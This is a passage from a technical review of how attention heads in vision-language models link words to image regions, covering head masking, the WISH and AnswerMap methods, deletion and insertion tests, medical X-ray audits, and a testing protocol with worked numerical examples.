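| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 84.1% | 33.4% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 50.7% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 64.5% | 32.1% |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy falls only 7 points with five heads masked but collapses with ten, so heads can evidently compensate for one another here too. With 20 masked, the models still write properly formatted boxes but put them in the wrong place.

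Masking the same heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B also lowered accuracy on other tasks, from 63.8% to 40.5% on questions about attributes such as color, from 83.9% to 61.5% on counting, and from 71.5% to 61.7% on visual mathematics. In one example, a model correctly called a utility bike purple before masking, but afterward wrote that the bike was "not clearly visible in the image". In the earlier comparison, the heatmap averaged over these heads stayed on the right object.

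Heads can be scored by how much the output tokens attend to the object, which is the standard version, or by how much the prompt tokens do. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 20.4% after masking the top 20 heads by output attention and 51.1% after masking the top 20 by prompt attention. Masking 20 heads chosen by output attention did more damage in all four models, but with only five heads masked, the order was reversed in two of them. A head that clearly links a question word to its object may therefore not be one the model depends on most when it answers.

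Which heads tie words to regions seems to depend more on the base language model than on the VLM built on it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B have different image encoders but started from the same language model. Their lists of 20 heads have 15 in common, whereas two random lists would share about 0.5 on average. An analyst could probably reuse a published list for a new VLM with the same base model, after a quick check.

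However, masking a head by zeroing its output also removes any information it passes between text tokens, so the damage can't all be attributed to losing attention on the image. The random heads are also a weak control if they come from the whole network, because the retrieval heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B all lie in layers 14 to 19. Masking random heads from those layers would be a stricter comparison.

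### Naming an object and locating it

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, selected heads by intervention from the start. They took 50 photos and made a second version of each in which an image-editing model had replaced the object with background. They ran a VLM on the edited photo while copying in one head's activations from the original run, at the positions of the prompt tokens. If this restores the correct answer, the head carries information about the object. With $P$ for perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the correct answer more likely, the head's score is

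$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{copied}}}{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

If the perplexity is 5 on the edited photo, 2 on the original and 4.4 with one head copied in, that head closes 20% of the gap.

Nearly all heads scored close to zero. In LLaVA-1.5, most of the higher-scoring heads are in layers 11 to 16, both for naming an object and for locating it. In InternVL3.5-8B, the strongest are in layers 16 to 22. The other studies found heads in the same parts of these models. Kang and colleagues' two best heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B are in layer 14, and 18 of the 20 visual retrieval heads in InternVL3.5-8B are in layers 17 to 22.

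Naming and locating shared two of their ten strongest heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Among the top 50, they shared 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15 in the 13B version and 18 in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the two tasks rely on largely distinct heads. Whether an overlap of 20 is small depends on the comparison, because two random sets of 50 from all 1,024 heads would share two or three, while two from layers 11 to 16 alone would share 13. The overlap therefore clearly shows that the tasks use the same layers, but it is much weaker evidence that they use the same heads.

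Disabling the naming heads also made the models much worse at locating objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take this as evidence that a model first identifies an object and then determines its extent. That is plausible, but some of the damage may come from disabling heads that both tasks use. A head can therefore affect the predicted box even if its attention map doesn't show where the object is.

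In another experiment, they shuffled the visual tokens within an object's outline before the language model received them. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for locating objects stayed at 35.3%, which suggests that it relies on which cells belong to the object and not on how they are arranged. A bright cell in its attention map is therefore weak evidence that the model was attending to that particular part of an object, such as the left end of a knife. InternVL3.5-8B's score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, so the arrangement does matter for that model.

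### The effect of one head on one word

Wahba and colleagues choose a new set of heads for every word a model writes. Their method, WISH, estimates how much the word's score would fall if a head could no longer attend to certain image tokens. Like DEX-AR, WISH uses a provisional score, read from the vector at the current position after the head's layer.

Let $a_k$ be the head's weight on token $k$, and $G_k$ the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight. Blocking a set $R$ of image tokens with total weight $B$ changes each weight to $a_k'$. If the changes are small, the fall in the score is approximately each change times its gradient:

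$$\Delta \approx \sum_k G_k\,(a_k - a_k')$$

A blocked token loses its whole weight $a_j$. The softmax divides every remaining weight by $1-B$, as in any knockout, so a remaining token gains $a_k B/(1-B)$. Substituting both changes gives

$$\Delta \approx \sum_{j \in R} a_j G_j - \frac{B}{1-B}\sum_{k \notin R} a_k G_k$$

The first term is the evidence removed, and the second corrects for the weight that moves elsewhere. With $\bar{G} = \sum_k a_k G_k$ for the average gradient over the whole row, the two combine into

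$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} a_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - B}$$

A token therefore counts as evidence only if its gradient is above the row's average. WISH puts exactly those image tokens into $R$, because including the others would let evidence against the word cancel evidence for it.

The knockout example from earlier can serve as a check. The word "knife" had a weight of 0.50, the handle 0.30 and the rest of the image 0.20, and blocking the handle lowered the first component of the head's output from 1.70 to 0.71. If the word's score rises by 1 for each unit of that component, the gradients are 1, 4 and 0, and their weighted average is 1.70. Of the image tokens, only the handle is above this average:

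$$\Delta \approx \frac{0.30 \times (4 - 1.70)}{1 - 0.30} = 0.99$$

This equals the actual fall because the invented score is a linear function of the output. In real models the formula is an approximation, but for a typical word its rank correlation with exact knockouts was above 0.999 in all six VLMs tested. The exact version takes 11 to 13 times as long as the formula when computed for many words at once.

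In one example, LLaVA-1.5 wrote the word "sheep" in a caption. WISH scored all 1,024 heads and sorted them by score, which gave a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. It kept the 71 heads before the point where the curve lies farthest below a straight line between its ends. For each of these heads, it computed a map of positive gradients and replaced every cell with the median of its three-by-three neighborhood, which removes isolated bright cells. The final heatmap is a weighted median of the 71 maps, in which the top-ranked head has 71 times the weight of the last.

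The number of selected heads varies by word. For objects in one set of photos, it ranged from 16 to 136 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an average of 59. Selection improves the maps' overlap with the named object. Averaged over the six models, the overlap score was 36.6 with the selected heads, 26.5 when WISH used every head with a positive score, and 17.4 with random heads.

### Where WISH wins and loses

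Wahba and colleagues first blocked attention to the entire image in the heads WISH selected. On photos from COCO, this lowered the log-probability of the object's name by 0.53 to 1.75, depending on the model, which left the name with between 59% and 17% of its former probability. On Pascal VOC the falls were 0.21 to 0.88, while blocking random sets of the same number of heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04. Heads chosen by DEX-AR's weighting had about two thirds of WISH's effect. Every other criterion, including two that used the object's true outline, averaged at most 37% of it.

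The second test hid or restored parts of the image according to the finished heatmap. WISH did better than both TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 comparisons. It fell short mainly on ImageNet, where each photo has one class label, and in the model GLM-4.6V. On VQAv2 questions, its advantage over a plain average of all attention maps was modest. The plain average's deletion scores ranged from 0.29 to 1.09, and WISH's differed by −0.01 to +0.12. For a VQA answer, choosing heads this way may hardly be worth the extra work in some models.

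Results for overlap depend on the measure. WISH matched object outlines best in all six models on Pascal VOC, by 1.1 to 10.3 points, and in five of six on COCO. However, it never ranked first in the 12 comparisons of the share of a map's total that falls inside the outline, so its maps cover objects well but also extend beyond them.

The brightest cell is also unreliable. In a smaller test, it lay on the object for 75.5% of words in LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 38.5% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 21.6% in GLM-4.6V. EAGLE, which finds decisive regions by running the model repeatedly with parts of the photo hidden, reached 85.3%, 68.1% and 73.0% respectively, but it needs about 4,100 runs per word and takes at least 2,600 times as long.

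### What the map for "a" shows

WISH's map for a small word can highlight an object that the caption names later. Wahba and colleagues call this look-ahead grounding. In a caption that describes a woman in a numbered green vest and ends with "leads a horse", the map for the opening article highlights the woman, and the map for the "a" before "horse" highlights part of the horse. In a caption about three children on a motorcycle, the map for "Three" highlights the children and the map for "on" highlights the motorcycle.

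To test whether these regions matter, they hid the area highlighted for a small word and measured the probability of the noun it introduces. Over 2,984 nouns in six models, this lowered the noun's log-probability by 0.52 more than hiding the areas highlighted for other small words in the same caption (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62). Maps of plain attention gave a difference of 0.34, so the effect isn't specific to WISH. The maps overlapped with the object about to be named only 2.7 points better than with the other objects.

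This makes it risky to assume that a row shows what the model associates with the word labeling it. A decoder produces each word from the row of the token before it, so the row labeled "leads" produces "a", and the row labeled "a" produces "horse". The map for "a" therefore comes from the "leads" row, and it already highlights the horse, which the model names two tokens after "leads". The model is probably preparing to produce the next noun, although the row's label suggests that it associates the verb with the horse.

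Some evaluations assume that words such as "a" have no visual content and penalize any map that links them to a region, which would count a correct map as an error. Look-ahead is another reason to leave articles out of a shuffled-word baseline, because an article may link to the same object as the noun that follows it. Wahba and colleagues tested words that models wrote, so it is unclear to what extent the rows for question words show the same look-ahead.

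### Overlap as a criterion and as evidence

Localization heads are the easiest to find and read, because they require no annotations and each entry in their maps is still a share of attention. But in all four models that *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* compared, masking them harmed grounding less than masking visual retrieval heads did. Visual retrieval heads have the strongest evidence that a model needs them, although this evidence concerns a general skill and doesn't show which heads mattered for a particular answer. Finding them requires annotations, but 5 to 10 examples are enough to find nearly the same set.

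WISH is the only one of these methods designed for that purpose, but its maps show gradients instead of attention. Like DEX-AR, it can miss image information that reached the answer through the question's tokens.

Selected heads are harder to judge when they were chosen using boxes. Suppose 1,024 heads all have a true overlap of 0.10 with the right object, and chance moves each measured value by a standard deviation of 0.05. The best measured value will be around 0.26, and it will fall back to 0.10 on new photos. Choosing heads on one set of photos and testing them on another solves this problem. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* used 200 photos to choose heads and 8,611 others to test them.

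New photos don't solve a second problem. If an analyst selects heads because they match boxes, a good match on other photos confirms that the heads find objects, but it is no evidence that the model relies on them. Wahba and colleagues compared 64 heads chosen in different ways and built a map from each set by the same method:

| Heads chosen by | Overlap with the object | Effect of deleting the marked region |
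|---|---|---|
| WISH's score | 36.7 | 2.19 |
| Fit of the head's gradient map to the true outline | 41.3 | 2.07 |
| Attention to the object | 16.7 | 1.31 |
| Chance | 17.5 | 1.03 |

Heads chosen using the outline produced the best-looking maps, but deleting what those maps marked did less damage. The heads that attended most to the object gave maps that were no better placed than those from random heads. Visual retrieval heads also attend strongly to the object but work well, probably because they are selected for doing so on average over 200 photos, whereas this comparison ranked heads again for every word. Kang and colleagues' score fell by 20 points when they similarly chose heads separately for each photo.

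Localization heads avoid this circularity because they were selected without boxes, so their 87% is fair evidence of where they attend. In layer profiling, the selection nearly guarantees a high AUROC. Better support comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of each photo to which the chosen layers gave little attention, then asked the question again. With profiling, 73.4% of answers were exactly correct, compared with 71.0% without it.

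The evaluation of WISH is also partly circular, because its score estimates the effect of blocking attention to the image, and the test it wins in all six models measures that same effect. Hiding pixels is a more independent test, and on that test WISH failed to beat both rivals in 8 of 48 comparisons.

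## Testing whether a linked region affects the answer

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The dispute began with small text models, and the two sides' findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older type of text model, with an attention layer on top. They compared each word's attention weight with that word's gradient and with the change in the output when they removed the word. The correlations were mostly weak. They then kept the rest of the trained network fixed and replaced the attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. In many cases the output hardly changed.

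In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set selected attention weights to zero in text classifiers, rescaled the others and checked whether the decision changed. Removing larger weights tended to affect the decision more, but the relation was noisy, and gradients often predicted the effect better than the weights did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention together with its other parts, so replacing the weights afterward, one input at a time, doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce the replacements. They proposed tests that take training into account. In one, they gave every word the same weight. On some datasets the model did about as well as before, so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's output. In another, they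 fed fixed attention weights to a simpler network. It did better with weights from a normally trained model than with weights from a model trained to give similar outputs using different attention. They concluded that the earlier work had not disproved attention's usefulness as an explanation, and that whether attention is an explanation depends on how one defines "explanation".

Both sides accept that a large weight doesn't by itself show that the output depended on the token. The example in which three different rows gave the output (3.46, 0.54) also shows this. None of these papers showed that attention is always unrelated to what a model uses, and all of them tested text models far simpler than a VLM with a thousand heads. To test whether a VLM's answer depends on a region, an analyst has to change the image or the attention and see what happens to the answer.

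### Hiding, restoring and comparing regions

The common tests differ in what a good score shows, and each needs its own control:

| Test | Control | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the marked region | hide a random region of equal size | the answer needed something in the region |
| Restore the marked region in a blurred image | restore a random region of equal size | the region holds enough for the answer |
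| Compare the map with the place the model points to | a random map | the map agrees with the model's own location for the object |
| Compare the map with a person's box | the same box, shifted elsewhere | the map agrees with the person |

Only the first two change the input, so only they can show that the answer depended on a region. The first measures whether the region is necessary for the answer, and the second measures whether it is sufficient.

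Many studies hide the image in steps, starting with the cells that the map ranks highest. If $p(b)$ is the probability of the original answer after hiding a fraction $b$ of the image, the deletion score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{deletion score} = \int_0^1 p(b)\,db$$

Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full photo and falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 as the analyst hides each further quarter in the map's order. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.23, which is the deletion score. If the analyst hides cells at random instead and the probabilities are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, the area is 0.54. A lower deletion score is better. The insertion score is the same area for an image that starts out blurred and regains its cells in the map's order, so a higher score is better.

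*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a clear result for an image classifier that recognizes hand signs. On 200 images, gradient-based maps had a deletion score of 0.081 and an insertion score of 0.888, compared with 0.211 and 0.605 for random order. A second method produced sharper maps that left out useful context. When the classifier received only the region these maps marked, its confidence fell by an average of 97.4%.

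Comparisons with boxes need a correction for size. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) divides the share of a word's image attention that falls inside an object's region by the share of the image that the region covers, does the same for the rest of the image, and compares the two densities. Suppose a box covers 5% of the photo and receives 20% of the attention. The density is $0.20/0.05 = 4$ inside and $0.80/0.95 = 0.84$ outside, so the inside density is 83% of their sum. Uniform attention would give 50% for a box of any size. The correction doesn't remove a preference for the middle of the picture, where objects often are, so the shifted box is still useful.

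### Redundant evidence and unnatural images

A deletion test can miss a region that the model uses if the same evidence is available elsewhere. Suppose a photo shows two knives and the question is "Is there a knife?" The probabilities are invented:

| Visible | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| both knives | 0.98 |
| left knife only | 0.96 |
| right knife only | 0.95 |
| neither | 0.10 |

Hiding either knife lowers the probability by at most 0.03, so hiding one region at a time would make both knives seem irrelevant, even though restoring either one is almost enough for the answer. For "Is the knife to the left of the plate?", however, hiding either object removes information the model needs, and restoring only one is not enough.

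Some of the evidence for an answer may not be in the image. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed a large fraction of the image tokens and found that scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark hardly fell. A deletion test can't show whether the remaining tokens repeated the evidence, a rough impression of the scene was enough, or the wording of the question suggested the answer.

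Redundancy also varies between questions. According to *AnswerMap*, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attention's faithfulness depends on the input, and that often no attended region is necessary on its own. A benchmark average can hide this variation, because a moderate score may come from maps that are slightly informative on every question or very informative on a minority of them.

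Hiding a region can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. Few training photos contain gray rectangles, so the model might treat one as an object or become more inclined to say "no". A mask cut exactly along an object's outline still shows the object's shape. Masking random regions with the same shape and fill controls for some of these effects. Repeating the test with blur instead of gray shows whether the fill matters, though blur can leave large objects recognizable.

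### AnswerMap against attention

*AnswerMap* compared its own maps with attention in the most direct test of this kind on general VLMs. For each horizontal or vertical strip of the photo, shown alone, the score is the probability that the model answers "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the queried object is there. The value of a cell is the product of its row's score and its column's score:

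$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\; p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Each cell's score is its row's score multiplied by its column's score, so a cell in a row with 0.9 and a column with 0.8 gets 0.72, while a cell in the same row and a column with 0.1 gets 0.09. The scores reflect sufficiency, because the model never sees the rest of the photo. A known flaw of multiplying the scores is that, with two knives at opposite corners, the map also highlights the two empty corners, where the row of one knife crosses the column of the other. The method needs only the probabilities of the first answer token, so it also ran on the closed model GPT-6 Sol.

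In the first test, Qwen3-VL-4B pointed to the object that a phrase describes, and an AUC measured how highly each map ranked the cell containing that point (0.5 is chance). The second test grayed out the 8 highest-ranked cells of an 8 by 8 grid, one eighth of the image, and counted how many previously correct answers changed. It used 400 questions from TextVQA and 800 from GQA.

| Map | AUC at the model's own point | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
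|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The paper's conclusion that attention fails both tests is right for GQA, where hiding the attended cells changed no more answers than hiding random ones. It is too harsh for TextVQA, where hiding the attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as hiding random ones, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Blurring the cells instead of graying them out gave almost the same figures: 19.3% for attention, 8.7% for random cells and 54.0% for AnswerMap.

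Attention's 18.8% also illustrates the problem with averages. If attention were as good as AnswerMap on a fraction $x$ of the questions and no better than random on the rest, then

$$53.4x + 8.2(1-x) = 18.8$$

and $x$ is 0.23. The result therefore fits a map that works well on about a quarter of the questions just as it fits a map that is weakly informative on all of them.

*AnswerMap* attributes the low AUC to sinks, but a preference for the edges of the image may also contribute. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* found a consistent bias toward the border in VLM attention, and a map that favors the border will rank a central object below a random cell. The average position of the attention fits this explanation. It fell inside the annotated box for 40.0% of the phrases, compared with 40.5% for the center of the image.

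The paper chose its "best" layer by trying all 36 layers on 200 examples, yet the last layer has a higher AUC on all three datasets tested. The search evidently optimized something other than the reported score, so 0.38 isn't the highest AUC attention could reach. The last layer's 0.464 is still below chance. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention reached 0.634, so the smaller model's below-chance result doesn't hold for the whole family.

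The pointing test is weaker evidence about faithfulness than the deletion test. On the phrases in the table, the model's own point was inside the correct box 94.5% of the time, so agreeing with the model was nearly the same as agreeing with a person. The test also favors AnswerMap, because the model has to find the same object for both the strips and the pointing prompt.

A smaller weakness of the deletion test is that it may favor maps whose highest cells are close together. AnswerMap's highest cells tend to share a few rows and columns, so they often form a block that can cover a whole word or object. Attention's highest cells may be scattered, so hiding them could leave enough of the word visible to read. A random region with the same shape as each map's region would be a fairer control than one with only the same number of cells.

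AnswerMap's deletion result depends little on its design. Hiding one cell at a time, which takes about four times as many runs, came within one percentage point of AnswerMap's result on TextVQA in the three other models tested. Both methods are based on how the model's output responds to different parts of the image, while attention weights come from inside the network.

Two further experiments help interpret such scores. In the first, the model received the full photo and an enlarged crop of the region AnswerMap had marked. The marked crop corrected 50% of the model's 42 wrong TextVQA answers, while a random crop corrected 38%. The main difference was that random crops made more correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.6% without a crop, 92.4% with the marked crop and 89.0% with a random one.

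The second experiment used questions about whether an object is in the photo. Hiding the marked region reversed 41.0% of correct "yes" answers, while hiding a random region reversed 1.4%. For "yes" answers about objects that weren't there, the figures were 69.5% and 11.2%. Something in the marked region, perhaps a similar object, had supported these false answers. A successful deletion test therefore shows that the answer depended on the region, but it doesn't show that the region contains the object or that the answer is right.

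### Attention on chest X-rays

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested medical VLMs, where a misleading heatmap could do more harm. The study covered three versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model, and several other VLMs. Its attention maps showed the last text token's attention to the image, averaged over all heads in layers 10 to 20.

They first measured how well the strongest tenth of the attention covered boxes that radiologists had drawn in 637 X-rays. For the base version of MedGemma, the coverage score was 0.037 for the correct box, 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a random box far away. Other layers showed the same pattern. Without the three control boxes, a reader might have taken 0.037 as a weak but real link to the finding.

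They then hid each of the 256 image patches in turn and measured how much the model's preference for its original answer fell, to estimate how much each patch mattered on its own. The rank correlation between this drop and attention was −0.098 for the base model, −0.050 and −0.168 for two fine-tuned versions, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B. These values are reliably below zero but too small to show that the model relies most on the patches it attends to least. Attention was a poor guide to which patches mattered. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, at 0.053 to 0.061.

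LLaVA-RAD, another medical VLM, had the highest correlation, 0.137, because it barely used the image. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding patches had almost no effect to compare with attention. An analyst should therefore check that a model uses the image at all before judging its attention maps.

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran two ordinary X-ray classifiers through parts of the same procedure to show that the tests can detect a good map. This comparison is less clear than the paper suggests. On a dataset with precise outlines, the brightest point of one classifier's map fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, 12.5 points above the shuffled control. Gradient-weighted attention in one version of MedGemma reached 39.7%, 17.1 points above its control. In the insertion and deletion tests, a classifier beat random order by 0.024, and no VLM differed from random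 order by more than that. The table of patch-hiding correlations doesn't include the classifiers, so it is unclear how high a good map would score on that test.

Like all tests that hide one small region at a time, the patch-hiding test can also miss the effect of a large finding. An enlarged heart covers many patches, and hiding one leaves the rest visible. There is strong evidence that these averaged maps shouldn't reassure a doctor, but weaker evidence that the models ignored the relevant anatomy. A test that hid whole boxes gave a mixed result for CheXagent, a VLM specialized in X-rays. On one dataset, hiding the radiologist's box had no clear effect beyond that of hiding a random region (0.038, 95% interval −0.025 to 0.100). On another, the additional effect was large (0.568), and it grew to 0.692 when the test used blur instead of gray, so the gray fill hadn't caused it.

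### A trained module with a large effect

The most favorable result comes from attention in a purpose-built module. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) adds a small network to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. As the model reasons, it writes out a point to check in the image. The added network uses that point to attend to the image and inserts 32 vectors of visual information into the text, and the model continues from there.

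Zhu and colleagues hid the regions to which this network attended most and measured accuracy on V\*, the benchmark about small details:

| Image | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.8% | |
| Random regions hidden | 77.7% | −6.1 points |
| Attended regions hidden | 36.5% | −47.3 points |

The 41-point gap is strong evidence that the attended regions contained information the model needed. It is less clear how that information reached the answer, because hiding pixels removes them from both the added network and the model's ordinary image tokens. To test the network's contribution, the team could have blocked its attention to these regions and left the photo intact. The paper's main text also doesn't give the number of hidden regions, which affects the size of both losses.

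Training probably explains part of the result. It rewarded the added network when the answer was correct and the network's attention resembled a reference map from another vision model. Without this reward, accuracy on V\* was nearly as high, at 82.6%. Zhu and colleagues didn't repeat the masking test on that version, so it is unknown whether the reward made the attention more faithful.

### Why the studies disagree

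*AnswerMap* selected a layer and the medical audit averaged over eleven layers, but neither selected individual heads. Averaging can hide the few heads that matter. Wahba and colleagues did select heads, and blocking attention to the image in those heads affected the predicted word more than blocking it in heads chosen by five other criteria. The poor scores of averaged attention therefore don't rule out a faithful link in a well-chosen head, but they do apply to the usual heatmap, which averages over all layers and heads.

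In *AnswerMap*'s test on GQA, raw attention did no better than chance, while the cells selected by Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted version changed nearly four times as many answers as random cells did. The attention weights were useful only when combined with gradients, which give the direction in which each weight moved the answer.

Training can bring a map closer to both the relevant object and the evidence the model uses. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained image classifiers and game-playing agents to concentrate their gradient-based maps inside outlines of the relevant objects. Overlap with the outlines rose sharply, and their measure of faithfulness improved by over 35% compared with recent work. The models were not VLMs and the maps were not attention weights, so the result only suggests what might work for VLMs.

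In a VLM that writes out its reasoning, training can also improve the match between attention and the named regions by changing the text. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* trained models to attend to the objects named in each reasoning step. The models mostly adapted their text to their existing attention, writing shorter steps that referred to larger regions. Attention overlaps more easily with a larger region, so part of a better score can come from vaguer wording. But attention to the named regions also rose when the researchers held the text constant.

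The task limits how large an effect any map can show. In TextVQA the answer is often a word printed in one place, and V\* asks about small details, so hiding the right spot removes the evidence. GQA asks about objects and relations, and many of its questions have only two likely answers. Even AnswerMap's regions changed only 22.4% of answers there. The size of the hidden region also matters. Mann and colleagues report a loss of 8.2 to 11.3 points after masking the top 30% of patches, more than twice the area that *AnswerMap* hid. Raw losses from different studies are therefore not comparable. A better measure is the difference between the loss from hiding the linked region and the loss from hiding a random region of the same size.

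### A short protocol with a worked reading

To test whether the regions linked to a question word affect the answers, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the heads, and the rule that turns their maps into regions, on one set of photos. Use other photos for the test.
2. Keep the questions the model answers correctly, and drop those it answers the same way when the image is blank.
3. Hide the marked region. As a control, hide a region of the same shape at a random position. Do both with gray and with blur.
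4. Blur the whole photo and restore only the marked region, then only the random one.
5. Leave the photo intact and block the word's attention to the marked region in the chosen heads. As a control, block the same number of other image tokens.
6. Compare the marked and random regions question by question.

Step 3 tests the region, while step 5 tests the link. Step 5 leaves the photo unaltered, but other heads and tokens can compensate for the blocked attention entries. Step 2 removes some good questions because a model will still guess many yes/no answers correctly without the image.

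Here is an invented result. The model answers 200 questions correctly, and 60 of the answers stay the same with a blank image. For the other 140, the analyst finds:

| Intervention | Marked region | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| Hide with gray | 42 answers change | 14 change |
| Hide with blur | 39 change | 13 change |
| Restore in a blurred photo (105 answers lost to blur) | 50 return | 10 return |
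| Block the word's attention to it | 5 change | 4 change |

Hiding the marked region changes 30% of the answers, and hiding a random one changes 10%, so the effect to report is the difference of 20 percentage points. Suppose 8 answers change in both cases, 34 only with the marked region and 6 only with the random one. If the marked and random regions were equally important, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 6 would occur less than once in 100,000 times. The 95% interval for the difference is about 12 to 28 points. Blurring the regions instead of filling them with gray gives nearly the same result, so the gray fill is unlikely to be the cause.

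The restoration test adds information about the 98 answers that did not change under the gray mask. Suppose 20 of the 50 answers that return are among them. For these questions, the marked region was enough to recover the answer, but the model also gave that answer without it, so the photo contained the evidence more than once. A deletion test alone would have counted these 20 maps as failures.

Blocking the word's attention changes 5 answers, compared with 4 for the control. The analyst can report that the chosen heads mark regions the answers often depend on. But there is no evidence that the direct link from the word to the region carried the information. The information may have reached the answer through other heads or through the rows of other tokens, such as the role label.

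For a single photo, the analyst can hide the marked region and 19 random regions of the same shape, one at a time, and record how far the probability of the original answer falls each time. If the marked region were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest fall. With 99 random regions, the chance would be 1 in 100.

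## What the links show about correct answers and reasoning

An analyst might link the word "knife" to the box around the knife in an image and show, by hiding the box, that the model's answer depends on it. This evidence does not show that the answer is probably right or that the model reasoned the way the link suggests.

### The right region and the wrong answer

Liu and colleagues tested whether VLMs fail because they miss the evidence in a photo or because they don't use it. They used questions from VisualCoT, a dataset that includes boxes around the evidence. For every layer, they compared the mean attention per token inside and outside these boxes, separately for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers, the evidence received much more attention than the rest of the image in both groups. They use the term "seeing but not believing" for cases where a model attends to the evidence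 but still answers wrongly.

In the examples, a model refuses to answer although the evidence is there, gives only part of the answer, or invents something. One model connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

A group average can hide cases in which the model missed the evidence. If the evidence gets 10 times the attention of the rest in 60% of wrong answers and no extra attention in the other 40%, the average ratio is still 6.4. Calling a large attention weight "seeing" can also overstate what it shows, since a model may attend to a line of print that its image encoder has not resolved.

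To find out whether the models could use the evidence, Liu and colleagues ran the darkening test described earlier. With $I$ for the brightness of a pixel and $e$ for the smoothed attention there, scaled from 0 to 1, the new brightness is

$$\hat{I} = (0.5 + 0.5\,e)\,I$$

A pixel with full attention keeps its brightness and one with none loses half. These are the average scores on four sets of questions, mostly about printed text:

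| Model | Attention taken from | Original photo | Highlighted photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | itself | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | itself | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | itself | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | itself | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4% | 54.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3% | 83.2% |
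| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3% | 82.9% |

The average gain is 5.67 points, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B has the largest, at 11.1 points. But the LLaVA and InternVL models ran out of memory during attention extraction, so the team gave them photos highlighted with Qwen's attention maps. Their gains show that a model benefits when something else points out the evidence, but not whether its own attention had found it. The four models that used their own maps gained 5.5 points on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gain is a net correction of about a fifth of its errors, so most of its errors have some other cause or need more than highlighting to fix.

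The highlighted photo also came with a different prompt, which instructed the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. A simpler instruction to focus on the evidence, given with the original photo, changed scores by less than one point, but it didn't restrict the wording of the answer. The paper's "exact match" scores are often higher than its token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. This is impossible under the paper's definitions, since an exact match earns full marks on both, so the scoring must be looser than described. Some of the gain may therefore come from how the models phrased their answers. The experiment also had no control with a randomly placed highlight, which matters because even random crops corrected many wrong answers in *AnswerMap*'s crop experiment.

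### Sharp attention and correct answers

Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between how tightly a model's attention is focused and whether its answer is correct, contrary to a common assumption about heatmaps. They averaged each layer's attention over its heads and the answer's tokens, then measured the entropy of the resulting map and counted its separate clumps. Over 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of extra clumps (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 with entropy.

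They then compared several signals on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photo. A hidden state is the vector at a token's position after a given layer, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict from such vectors whether the answer is right. The scores are AUROC, so 0.5 is chance:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
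| Probability of the answer given | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
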